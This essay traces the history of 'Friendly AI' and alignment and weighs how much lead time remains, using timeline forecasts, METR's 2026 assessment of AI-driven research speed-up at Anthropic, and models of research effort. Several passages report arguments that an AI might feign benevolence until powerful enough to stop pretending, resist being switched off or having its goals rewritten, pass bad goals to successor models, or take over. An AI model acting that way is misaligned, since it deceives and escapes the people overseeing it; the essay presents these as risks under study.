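# Friendly AI and lead time: how long there is to solve alignment, and whether to start early

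## Friendly AI and the question of lead time

Friendly AI is highly capable artificial intelligence whose goals are reliably good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), brought the term into use around 2001. Most people in the field now say "aligned AI" instead. Yudkowsky and others who worried about the problem also argued that the work of making such an AI safe must begin long before anybody can build one. This was awkward to defend when AI seemed fifty years off, because people would have had to spend their careers on a machine whose design nobody knew. Many forecasters in 2026 expect such an AI within years rather than decades, so it may be too late to begin the work as far ahead as Yudkowsky and the others wanted.

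Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. It is defined by its effects, so a system could qualify while still failing at things most people find easy. Superintelligence is an AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of this definition, which includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, while admitting that it is vague.

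A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, and the best ones give a probability for each year. Lead time is the time between the start of safety work and when its results are needed. A claim about lead time therefore means little without a stated level of AI that sets the deadline, since AGI and superintelligence could arrive weeks or years apart.

Lead time depends on the intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI ability driven by AI doing AI research. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that the machines it designed would design better ones again. "Foom" is the nickname for the extreme version, in which one project quickly outgrows the rest of the world. A good deal of the argument about lead time depends on whether foom will happen. Some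 people who take AI seriously don't believe in it, and the best known of them is the economist Robin Hanson.

### What the term meant in 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI by behaviour, as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however advanced it later became. He left the internal mechanism open, but ruled out any method that depends on the AI remaining unintelligent or believing something false, because such a method fails once the AI improves.

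Yudkowsky also reversed the usual meaning of a cautious assumption. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue is cautious to assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing the bridge is cautious to assume ten times as much. Likewise, a cautious futurist supposes that AI will take months or years to pass the human level and that somebody can always pull the plug on a bad first version. A cautious designer of Friendly AI has to suppose that the takeoff will last weeks or hours and that the first attempt must contain no unrecoverable errors. Yudkowskyассumed a very fast takeoff partly as a safety margin, but he also thought it was the most likely case.

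### Why an AI would not be safe by default

Proponents expected AI to be indifferent to people rather than malicious. They argued that a capable planner can serve almost any goal, so intelligence alone does not guarantee decent goals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the planner has more resources and nobody switches it off or rewrites its aims. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) concluded that a superintelligence with nearly any final goal, even calculating digits of pi, would want resources that people depend on and would correctly see people as an obstacle to getting them.

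The obvious remedy is to give the AI a better goal, but proponents pointed out that people can write down very little of what they value. "Maximize human happiness" is short, but as MIRI points out, a powerful system might satisfy it by rewiring people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Testing would not settle the matter either. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. The paper also argued that an AI with good goals should keep them as it rewrites itself, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. By the same logic, an AI with bad goals should keep those too.

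Much of this reasoning assumes an AI with an explicitly programmed goal. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which developers train without writing in goals by hand. The FAQ anticipated this difficulty, listing neural networks among the designs that may have no "slot" for a goal and whose eventual goals would be hard to predict. The worry therefore still applies, but the hard part becomes reliably giving the system any intended goal, which comes before the question of which goal to choose.

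### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

MIRI's drafts still said "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but said "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to a participant in the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*. The participant remembered the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggesting the new term, but when another participant asked Russell, he denied having coined it. That December, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the research programme that used the term, set out in Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014). According to a comment in *Resolved Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the term came into wide use only in 2018, when a newsletter and then a research forum put "alignment" in their names.

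The meaning of "alignment" also changed. Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which is close to Friendly AI. Alignment now usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend, and it can also mean the research on how to do so. An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned in this sense but not Friendly. The difference matters for lead time because working out how to make a machine follow instructions may take much less time than working out what would be good for everyone.

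### The original case for starting early

The founding document does not contain the case for decades of preparation. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected even an all-out project to spend at least ten times fewer programmer-hours on Friendliness than on the rest of the AI. He thought it best for Friendly AI to arrive soon after computers became powerful enough, and he opposed slowing down. (In a later essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he reproached his 2001 self for not saying "Stop" even after noticing the problem.)

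However, one part of the later argument was already there. More computing power lowers the skill a team needs to build an AI, because brute force can substitute for insight. It doesn't obviously make Friendliness easier to achieve, since Yudkowsky took that to be a matter of design and understanding. AI therefore gets easier to build each year while Friendliness stays just as hard, so delaying the research gains nothing.

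By 2006 Yudkowsky's estimate of the work had grown. In a draft of the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he cited the rule of thumb that outstanding work in any field takes about ten years of effort, and inferred that researchers must start training full-time years before the world urgently needs them. He thought money could not make up for a late start. If a foundation suddenly offered a hundred million dollars, he predicted, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to fit, and the result would be "a mess of false solutions".

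The 2010 paper set out the case most fully. Yudkowsky and colleagues allowed that each improvement might be harder than the last, which would slow an intelligence explosion. They still thought a fast one more likely, partly because software was the missing piece, and by the time somebody wrote it, there might be enough cheap hardware to run many copies at high speed. The first AI with humanlike research ability might then reach superintelligence "more rapidly than researchers and policy-makers can develop adequate safety measures". They acknowledged that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within a few decades, and that the 1956 Dartmouth Conference, where the field began, had been embarrassingly overoptimistic. But past failures did not prove that AI would never come, and given the stakes, they thought it best to allow for its arrival in the medium term.

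If the explosion takes weeks, there will be no time to finish safety work after it begins. This leads to the claim that the solution must exist beforehand, whether AI is ten years away or a hundred. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the later version of the 2014 agenda, acknowledges that such machines "may be many decades away" but still calls it prudent to start early.

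But a fast explosion only determines when the safety work must be finished, not when it should start. Someone who expects the explosion to take hours or weeks, and also believes that AI is a century away and that the safety work takes five years, can reasonably wait a few decades before starting. If the explosion is slow, the deadline is less strict, because people can do some of the work while they watch the machines improve.

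Muehlhauser and Bostrom answered the objection that AI is too far off to work on now by pointing to incentives. Companies earn more from speed than from safety, and scientists pursue whatever Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, called "technically sweet" and argue about it afterwards. These incentives are a good reason to doubt that ordinary AI research will take care of safety, but they don't do much to show that safety work should be done this decade rather than next. The argument would also need an estimate of how long the work takes.

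### Comparing the time left with the time the work takes

Stuart Russell wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the right time to worry depends on when the problem will arrive and how long it will take to prepare a solution. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin preparing.

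Let T be the number of years until people need the solution, and D the number of years the work takes. Work that starts now succeeds in time only if

D ≤ T,

and work that starts after a wait of s years succeeds only if s + D ≤ T. The latest safe starting date is therefore T − D years from now. If that number is negative, it has already passed.

With an asteroid T is known and only D is in doubt. With AI both are in doubt, and comparing averages can then mislead badly. Take some invented numbers: T is 10, 30 or 100 years, D is 5, 20 or 50 years, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The average T is about 47 and the average D is 25, which seems to leave 22 years to spare. So a wait of 15 years looks free. It isn't:

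| | D = 5 | D = 20 | D = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 | in time only if work starts now | too late | too late |
| T = 30 | in time either way | in time only if work starts now | too late |
| T = 100 | in time either way | in time either way | in time either way |

Starting now succeeds in six of the table's nine cases, and waiting 15 years succeeds in four. The wait turns success into failure only in cases where AI comes within 30 years, so even a modest chance of early arrival can justify early work for somebody who thinks late arrival is more likely. In the remaining three cases, the work is too late even if it starts today, and only a smaller D or a larger T would help.

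So a shorter forecast strengthens the case for urgency only if the work can still finish in time. If T is certainly 100, the 15-year wait does no harm. If T is certainly 10, the wait causes failure when D is 5 but makes no difference when D is 20 or 50, because those efforts would fail anyway.

All this assumes that a year of work now achieves as much as a year of work later, the assumption that critics of early work most often reject. Suppose a year of work now takes only a fraction e of a year off the total. If e is 1, the table is unchanged. If e is 0, people who start now and people who start in 15 years will have the same amount left to do in 15 years, and both succeed in four cases of nine. Whether early work is necessary depends on how large D is relative to T, while whether it can be useful at all depends on e. People often argue for one and think they have shown the other. Russell's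 asteroid analogy makes this mistake easy, because astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit decades ahead, and so people assume without thinking that engineers could begin useful work on it at once.

In a conversation with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether early work on alignment would be useful (GiveWell 2011). He imagined a group of people who are faced with a bomb, know nothing about bombs, and don't know whether a bomb squad is coming. If they know too little, he argued, thinking up suggestions for the squad does no good, and they should turn to other important problems. A commenter on *MIRI’s technical research agenda* objected more mildly that safety and capability have to develop together, and that even a primitive working prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

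Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risk as advanced AI came closer, and for that reason favoured early projects whose benefits compound over time. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that understanding why a particular practical system solves the problem must wait until such systems exist, but argued that work on stating the problem precisely can begin now. They used computer chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to search a tree of possible moves. No computer could complete the search, but the description made the problem clear.

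Shannon's 1950 paper on searching trees of chess moves is a fair example of useful work done far ahead. IBM's Deep Blue, which searched such trees, beat the world champion 47 years later, in 1997. But Shannon already knew the rules of chess, and they didn't change in that time. Nobody in 2014 knew how the machine that MIRI hoped to make safe would work. The chess case therefore shows that e can be well above 0 for some problems, but not whether alignment was one of them.

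Yudkowsky had answered the charge of ignorance in 2006 by arguing that Friendly AI might be needed even if researchers couldn't make progress on it, and that if they were stuck, they should work out how to get unstuck as fast as possible. Karnofsky could accept that Friendly AI might be needed and still reserve the money for something else, since people who know nothing about bombs may also have no idea how to start learning about them.

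## How much time is left

Whether alignment work is already late depends first on T, the number of years until people need the solution. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, ties that date to the arrival of transformative AI rather than AGI. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if misaligned and that have doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because plans for making AI go well mostly have to produce results before the world reaches it.

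### Which date counts as the deadline

An AI could pass a test for AGI years before it could take over anything. Ord compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who might be the best applicant for any entry-level job and still be unfit to run Apple. He guesses that it could need from six months to twenty years to gain the missing experience, depending on the job. If a takeover requires such experience, the deadline for solving alignment falls some time after AGI arrives.

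The deadline could also fall before AGI. AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, and a model with bad goals that did most of the design work could pass those goals on to its successors. Alignment would then have to be solved by the time AI takes over the research, even if those systems still couldn't do an ordinary office job. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes several such dates, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome and the point at which AI is visibly in charge. Safety work has to be ready by the first of these, which may pass unnoticed.

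One reader objected that Ord's threshold is too vague to forecast, and that people will argue for years about whether an AI could take over, much as they already argue about AGI. Ord accepted that it was vague, but he thought a measurable substitute would only move the difficulty elsewhere. Forecasters who predict when AI will be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs, for example, still have to work out how that year relates to the deadline for alignment. They will also spend much of their effort on the last few jobs, some of which may stay with people for legal reasons unrelated to the danger.

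Small changes in definition can shift a forecast by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers about when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

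The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines several separate milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant firing all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which puts it between AGI and superintelligence. These milestones could arrive months or many years apart, and much of the disagreement between forecasters is about how long the gaps will be.

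### How the forecasts moved

In 2014 Ord cited a survey of experts with median dates of 2040 and 2050, which left roughly 26 to 36 years. Forecasts have since become much shorter. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell over five years from about 50 years to about 5. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed shortened their forecasts by about 30% between 2022 and 2023.

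Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, observed in 2025 that even "long" timelines to human-level AI had become short. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, a short timeline meant expecting human-level AI in ten or twenty years, and people who held this view argued that preparation should begin at once because it might take a long time. People with long timelines saw no sign that human-level AI would arrive within thirty years. By 2025, many of the staunchest believers in long timelines expected it in ten or twenty years, which would have counted as a short timeline before ChatGPT.

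Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) that ten conditions would all have to be met by that year. They gave a 60% chance that somebody would invent the necessary algorithms, 40% that AI would learn faster than people do, 16% that running it would cost less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work, 60% that cheap and capable robots would exist, and 46% that the supply of chips and power would grow enough. Each figure assumed that the earlier conditions had been met. Multiplied together, the figures give about 1%, and allowing for five possible derailments, such as war or regulation, lowered the estimate to about 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that there was time to prepare.

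That forecast can't be called wrong yet, since 2043 is still far off, but it was a weak reason to relax. It multiplies ten numbers, so the result is extremely sensitive to each of them. Raising the first five to 80% brings the total to 12%, and AI that speeds up research could raise several of those five at once. The definition is also too strict for judging how much time is left, because an AI could take over the work of designing its successors before anyone has built a cheap robot.

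Forecasts have sometimes moved later as well. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction of the year. The team later added a note explaining that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that their medians were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* includes the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, the team's best-known member. His median was 2027 in the summer of 2024, 2028 by April 2025, the end of 2029 by August 2025, and December 2030 by January 2026. One reason for the later dates was that AI was advancing more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities were moving at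 about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%.

The forecasts then began to move earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August he gave an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 more likely than not. These milestones differ from the ones in his earlier forecasts, so the dates don't form a single series. Even so, they show that a well-informed forecaster who publishes his reasoning can shift his estimates by years in both directions within eighteen months.

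### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

The November change rests mainly on an assessment by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR sent a small team to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

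METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4, perhaps because the earlier scores had understated Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

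The cause of the acceleration matters more for timelines than its speed. If a company progresses faster because it bought more chips, the acceleration ends when the money runs out, whereas acceleration that comes from AI could lead to further acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

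A doubling may sound modest. But as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument starts from the fact that progress comes from two sources, more computing power for training and better software for using it. If c is the growth rate of the first and a the growth rate of the second, progress overall grows at

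g = c + a.

Suppose computing power (c) and software (a) used to contribute equally to the rate of progress (g), so that c = a = 1 and g = 2. To double g to 4 while c stays at 1, a has to rise to 3. If software used to supply two thirds of the progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so with fixed computing power, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much labour, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed. Anthropic's staff informally report a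 speed-up of about twelve times.

Those self-reports deserve some suspicion. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 estimated that AI sped up their coding fourfold on average, while a METR study had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR believed its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Still, the gap is wide enough that the twelvefold estimate should not add much credibility to Cotra's tenfold one.

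If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on whether better AI adds research labour faster than the labour needed for each new discovery grows. METR's data show that it did for a year on one company's benchmarks, but they cannot show how long that will last.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that METR's findings implied AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. This is roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a pace that fast by November. They then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher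 between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In the runs of their main model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median arrival date was February 2027.

Several of the methods rely on METR's estimate and others rely on what Anthropic has published about itself, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. In August, the team had projected the Automated Coder from coding speed, company revenue and the length of tasks that AI could complete. They were encouraged that the three dates nearly matched, but the November evidence still surprised them. Their forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they are forecasts of what is technically possible rather than of what will happen.

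### Forecasts in late 2026

By 19 November the American government's trade press was covering the change. Croxton (2026) reported there, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Others expect something short of superintelligence, or expect it later. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, co-founders of the laboratory now called Google DeepMind, both give early dates for AGI but define it differently. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same laboratory, is one of the best-known defenders of later dates. He explained his position in a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

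| Forecaster | What arrives | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned, with technological progress doubled | median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably in 2027, if nobody slows down |
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody slows down |
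| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | two to three years |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | full automation | median 2040 |

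OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but companies set targets partly to motivate staff and attract investors. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. In an interview that Mowshowitz summarises, Christiano thought a takeover was possible within six to twelve months. Of the early forecasts, his is the closest to Ord's deadline because it concerns what AI might do to human control rather than which jobs it could do.

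Kokotajlo's date and Ord's differ by eleven years partly because they use different definitions. A Superhuman AI Researcher might not be able to take over the world, though Kokotajlo expects it to quickly produce a system that could. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is credible but probably won't happen. His median was also still 2038 in July 2026, four months before METR published its assessment.

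Even forecasters who predict early dates have been very unsure. In a distribution Kokotajlo published earlier in 2026, the most likely year for TED-AI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. His range for superintelligence extended to 2195. Someone who heard only "2030" would probably have imagined a range of 2029 to 2031. Ord thinks an intelligent policymaker who saw the whole distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when TED-AI would arrive, and Ord considers that a better summary than the median.

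### The case that decades remain

Kokotajlo expects a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep improving AI research while using a roughly fixed stock of computer chips and real-world data. Erdil argues that this would require each generation to get much more out of the same resources than the last, for many generations, so that perhaps ten years of progress took six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Without it, progress depends on building more chips and gathering more data, which take time however good the software is.

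METR's assessment does not settle this disagreement. A doubled pace could be the early stage of an explosion or a one-off improvement that will fade as the easy discoveries run out, and the two would look much the same after one year. Erdil can therefore accept METR's numbers and still think the evidence too weak for high confidence in an explosion. But even a moderate explosion would bring the deadline within a few years, and 10–20% is a high chance of an event that might remove human control.

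Ord has further reasons for doubting an early date. AI repeatedly goes from failing a benchmark to mastering it, but this doesn't show how many more it must master before reaching AGI. Some of the past growth in computing power came from companies spending more and switching existing chip production to AI, and neither can go on indefinitely. Recent leaps have mostly been in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so a model can practise millions of times. An AI learning to run a café profitably would have no such check, and might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first.

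The café argument is strongest against an early date for full automation. AI research partly involves code and measurable results, so AI might automate much of it without being able to run a café, then use that automated research to find ways of learning from less practice. Kokotajlo expects this. Ord replies that research also requires judging which questions matter and inventing new approaches, which existing systems hadn't shown they could do. If he is right, AI could do most of the hours of work while the pace of research still depended on people.

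In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave different grounds for a timeline of decades. They distinguished inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slower process of adoption by people and institutions. Electricity took decades to raise factory output because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take a similar time to transform the economy. They also argued that the danger comes from the power people give an AI system rather than from its intelligence.

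If that is right, the deadline for solving alignment need not arrive with a very capable model, because organisations could still decide what to connect the model to. The argument is strong for hospitals and courts, which adopt new tools slowly and for good reasons. It is much weaker for AI companies, which adopt their own tools almost at once. METR's assessment, published nineteen months later, concerned a case of this second kind, in which slow adoption in the rest of the economy did not stop Anthropic from speeding up its own research.

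Even forecasters who argue for timelines of decades no longer expect slow progress. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which is also the earlier of the two medians Ord cited in 2014. He also expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for PC games, and to control robots that do simple tasks such as folding laundry at about human speed. Patel had expected a debate, and the extent of the two men's agreement surprised him. Both thought society needed a serious plan whichever of them was right.

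### Reading a forecast as the years pass

Forecasters often look as though they are pushing their predictions back to avoid admitting a mistake. Sometimes they are, but a median can also move later when nobody has made one. Take Ord's forecast, which gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2038. If 2031 comes and the AI has not arrived, 20% of the original probability has gone. The part that lay between 2031 and 2038 was 50% − 20% = 30%, and it now has to be taken as a share of the 80% that remains:

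(0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.375.

Ord's original forecast gave a 20% chance of arrival by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2038. If 2031 passes without arrival, the chance of arrival by 2038 falls to 37.5%. The new median is the year by which the original forecast gave 60%, which is the 20% that has passed plus half of the remaining 80%. Ord would then have to name a later year than 2038, even though his original forecast was reasonable and nothing surprising had happened.

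The median date can move later even as the time left gets shorter. A 20% chance spread evenly over the five years to 2031 is about 4.4% a year. A 37.5% chance over the following seven years is about 6.5% a year. If that higher rate continued, the median as of 2031 would be around 2041. That is three years later than the old median of 2038, but only ten years away, while the old one was twelve years away in 2026.

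The passing of time without AI arriving explains only a little of Kokotajlo's move from 2028 to December 2030. Nine months passed between the two forecasts, and he had thought AI unlikely to arrive in that time, so its absence could have moved his median by only a few months. The rest came from evidence that progress was slower than he had expected. In November 2026, METR's evidence outweighed the effect of passing time and moved his forecast earlier.

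Unlike a median, the whole curve also gives the chance that a piece of safety work will finish before the deadline. On Ord's forecast, work that starts in 2026 has an 80% chance of being ready in time if it takes five years, and a 50% chance if it takes twelve. If TED-AI is the deadline, then on the November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, work that takes fourteen months has a 35–65% chance of being ready in time, unless somebody slows AI down.

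## How much time alignment research needs

Nobody knows whether alignment work will take two years, twelve, or a hundred. AI forecasters can at least extend trends in benchmarks and computing power, but no one has ever aligned a system more capable than people, so there is no earlier case to base an estimate on.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Giving every child in the world a laptop would be hard, but a planner could estimate the resources needed fairly well. An estimate for developing an economical fusion reactor, or for writing down exactly what people value, might be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to reason about such problems in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014).

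In his model, effort on a problem achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold, at which point the problem is completely solved. Suppose the threshold for alignment is somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, where a researcher-year is one person's work for one year. (These limits are invented.) Somebody who doesn't know even the order of magnitude should treat each tenfold step in that range as equally likely. There are four such steps, so each has a 25% chance of containing the threshold. Treating every number as equally likely would instead put 90% of the probability above 100,000, which is a confident claim that alignment is very hard.

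If x is the lowest plausible threshold, y the highest, and z the effort that people actually make, then

chance of success = log(z/x) / log(y/x).

With the invented limits, 1,000 researcher-years give a 25% chance of success and 10,000 give 50%. Each tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points, and each doubling adds log 2 / log 10,000, or about 7.5 points. The same extra effort therefore helps much less in a large field than in a small one. An extra 100 researcher-years adds about one point if the total would otherwise be 1,000, and about a hundredth of a point if it would be 100,000.

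Cotton-Barratt (2015) applied this relationship to AI safety in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He thought it suited any problem whose difficulty is so uncertain that no tenfold range should be given more than about a 30% chance of containing it.

If people have spent 10,000 researcher-years without success, only the two higher steps remain, so the chance that doubling the effort to 20,000 will work rises from 7.5% to 15%. This rise comes entirely from the assumption that a million researcher-years must be enough. Cotton-Barratt also considered a version with no upper limit, a Pareto distribution, in which the next doubling has the same chance of success however much effort has already failed. Both versions assume that the problem has a solution. Someone who thinks alignment has an 80% chance of being possible should multiply every figure by 0.8, which lowers the original 7.5% chance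 per doubling to 6%.

The model is also wrong when part of the work is predictable. If making an AI safe is certain to take 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing, the first 999 cannot be enough, and the total effort needed may well be only a little over 1,000. Steady progress on parts of a problem also doesn't show that the whole is nearly finished, since one part may contain almost all the difficulty.

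Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* considers whole fields of research rather than single problems. For a single problem, the smooth curve reflects only people's uncertainty, and the actual result is still all or nothing. A field with many problems of varying difficulty should keep producing results, but at a slowing rate. Alignment could resemble either. If an unsafe AI has many separate faults, each repair makes it somewhat safer, but if there is one central problem, an effort that stops just short of solving it may achieve very little.

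How much of this effort fits in before the deadline depends on how many people do the work. Suppose that 1,000 people work on alignment, starting from nothing. In the twelve years to Ord's median of 2038, they would do 12,000 researcher-years of work, which gives a 52% chance of success with the invented limits. In two years they would do 2,000 researcher-years, which gives 33%, or 19 percentage points less. On these assumptions, spending money to hire six times as many people would make up for the lost ten years, provided that 6,000 people can do in two years what 1,000 can do in twelve.

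### Whether more people can make up for fewer years

Robin Hanson argued that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted". He was replying to *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a 2019 post by the computer engineer Wei Dai that listed reasons to work on alignment urgently even if there is no foom. Hanson allowed that some problems take a certain amount of time regardless of resources, but alignment didn't seem to him to be one of them. This was part of his case for saving resources until the danger is closer.

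One commenter doubted the premise, because scientific fields that received a thousand times the resources had not progressed a thousand times as fast. The commenter suggested three possible reasons: researchers had already made the easy discoveries, a few exceptionally talented and motivated people do most of the important work, or large groups can't keep track of one another's best results. If only the first reason applies, Hanson's point still holds, because the easy discoveries run out after the same total effort whether people spend it early or late. Either of the other two would weaken it, because a foundation with five years left could not easily fix a shortage of talent or poor coordination with money.

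Another commenter compared alignment to inventing general relativity or proving the Poincaré conjecture, and raised two objections. A better way of finding talented people would answer the first, that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein. The second, that fifty Einsteins would not have found the theory fifty times as fast, implies that even unlimited talent needs some minimum time.

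A third participant guessed from experience that a software project's output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By this rule, going from ten programmers to a hundred only doubles the output. The rule can't hold for very small teams, because the logarithm of one is zero and a lone programmer would produce nothing. The same participant suggested that alignment might be an exception. Landing on the moon required thousands of people to coordinate their work, but a small team could invent public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. If alignment needs one breakthrough like that, many teams can look for it separately, and the chance that one of them succeeds grows with the number of teams.

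Suppose each team has a 2% chance of making the breakthrough in any year, including its first. A single team would wait fifty years on average, while fifty independent teams would have a 64% chance of success each year, and one of them would probably succeed within two years. If instead every promising approach takes thirty years to work out, fifty teams will also need thirty years, and the extra teams will only make it more likely that one of them has a good approach.

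### Serial depth

A builder can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many workers arrive. Ord used this example in his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project to explain serial depth, the part of a problem whose steps must follow one another. If a problem contains s years of serial work, plus p researcher-years that n people can share equally, then

time = s + p/n.

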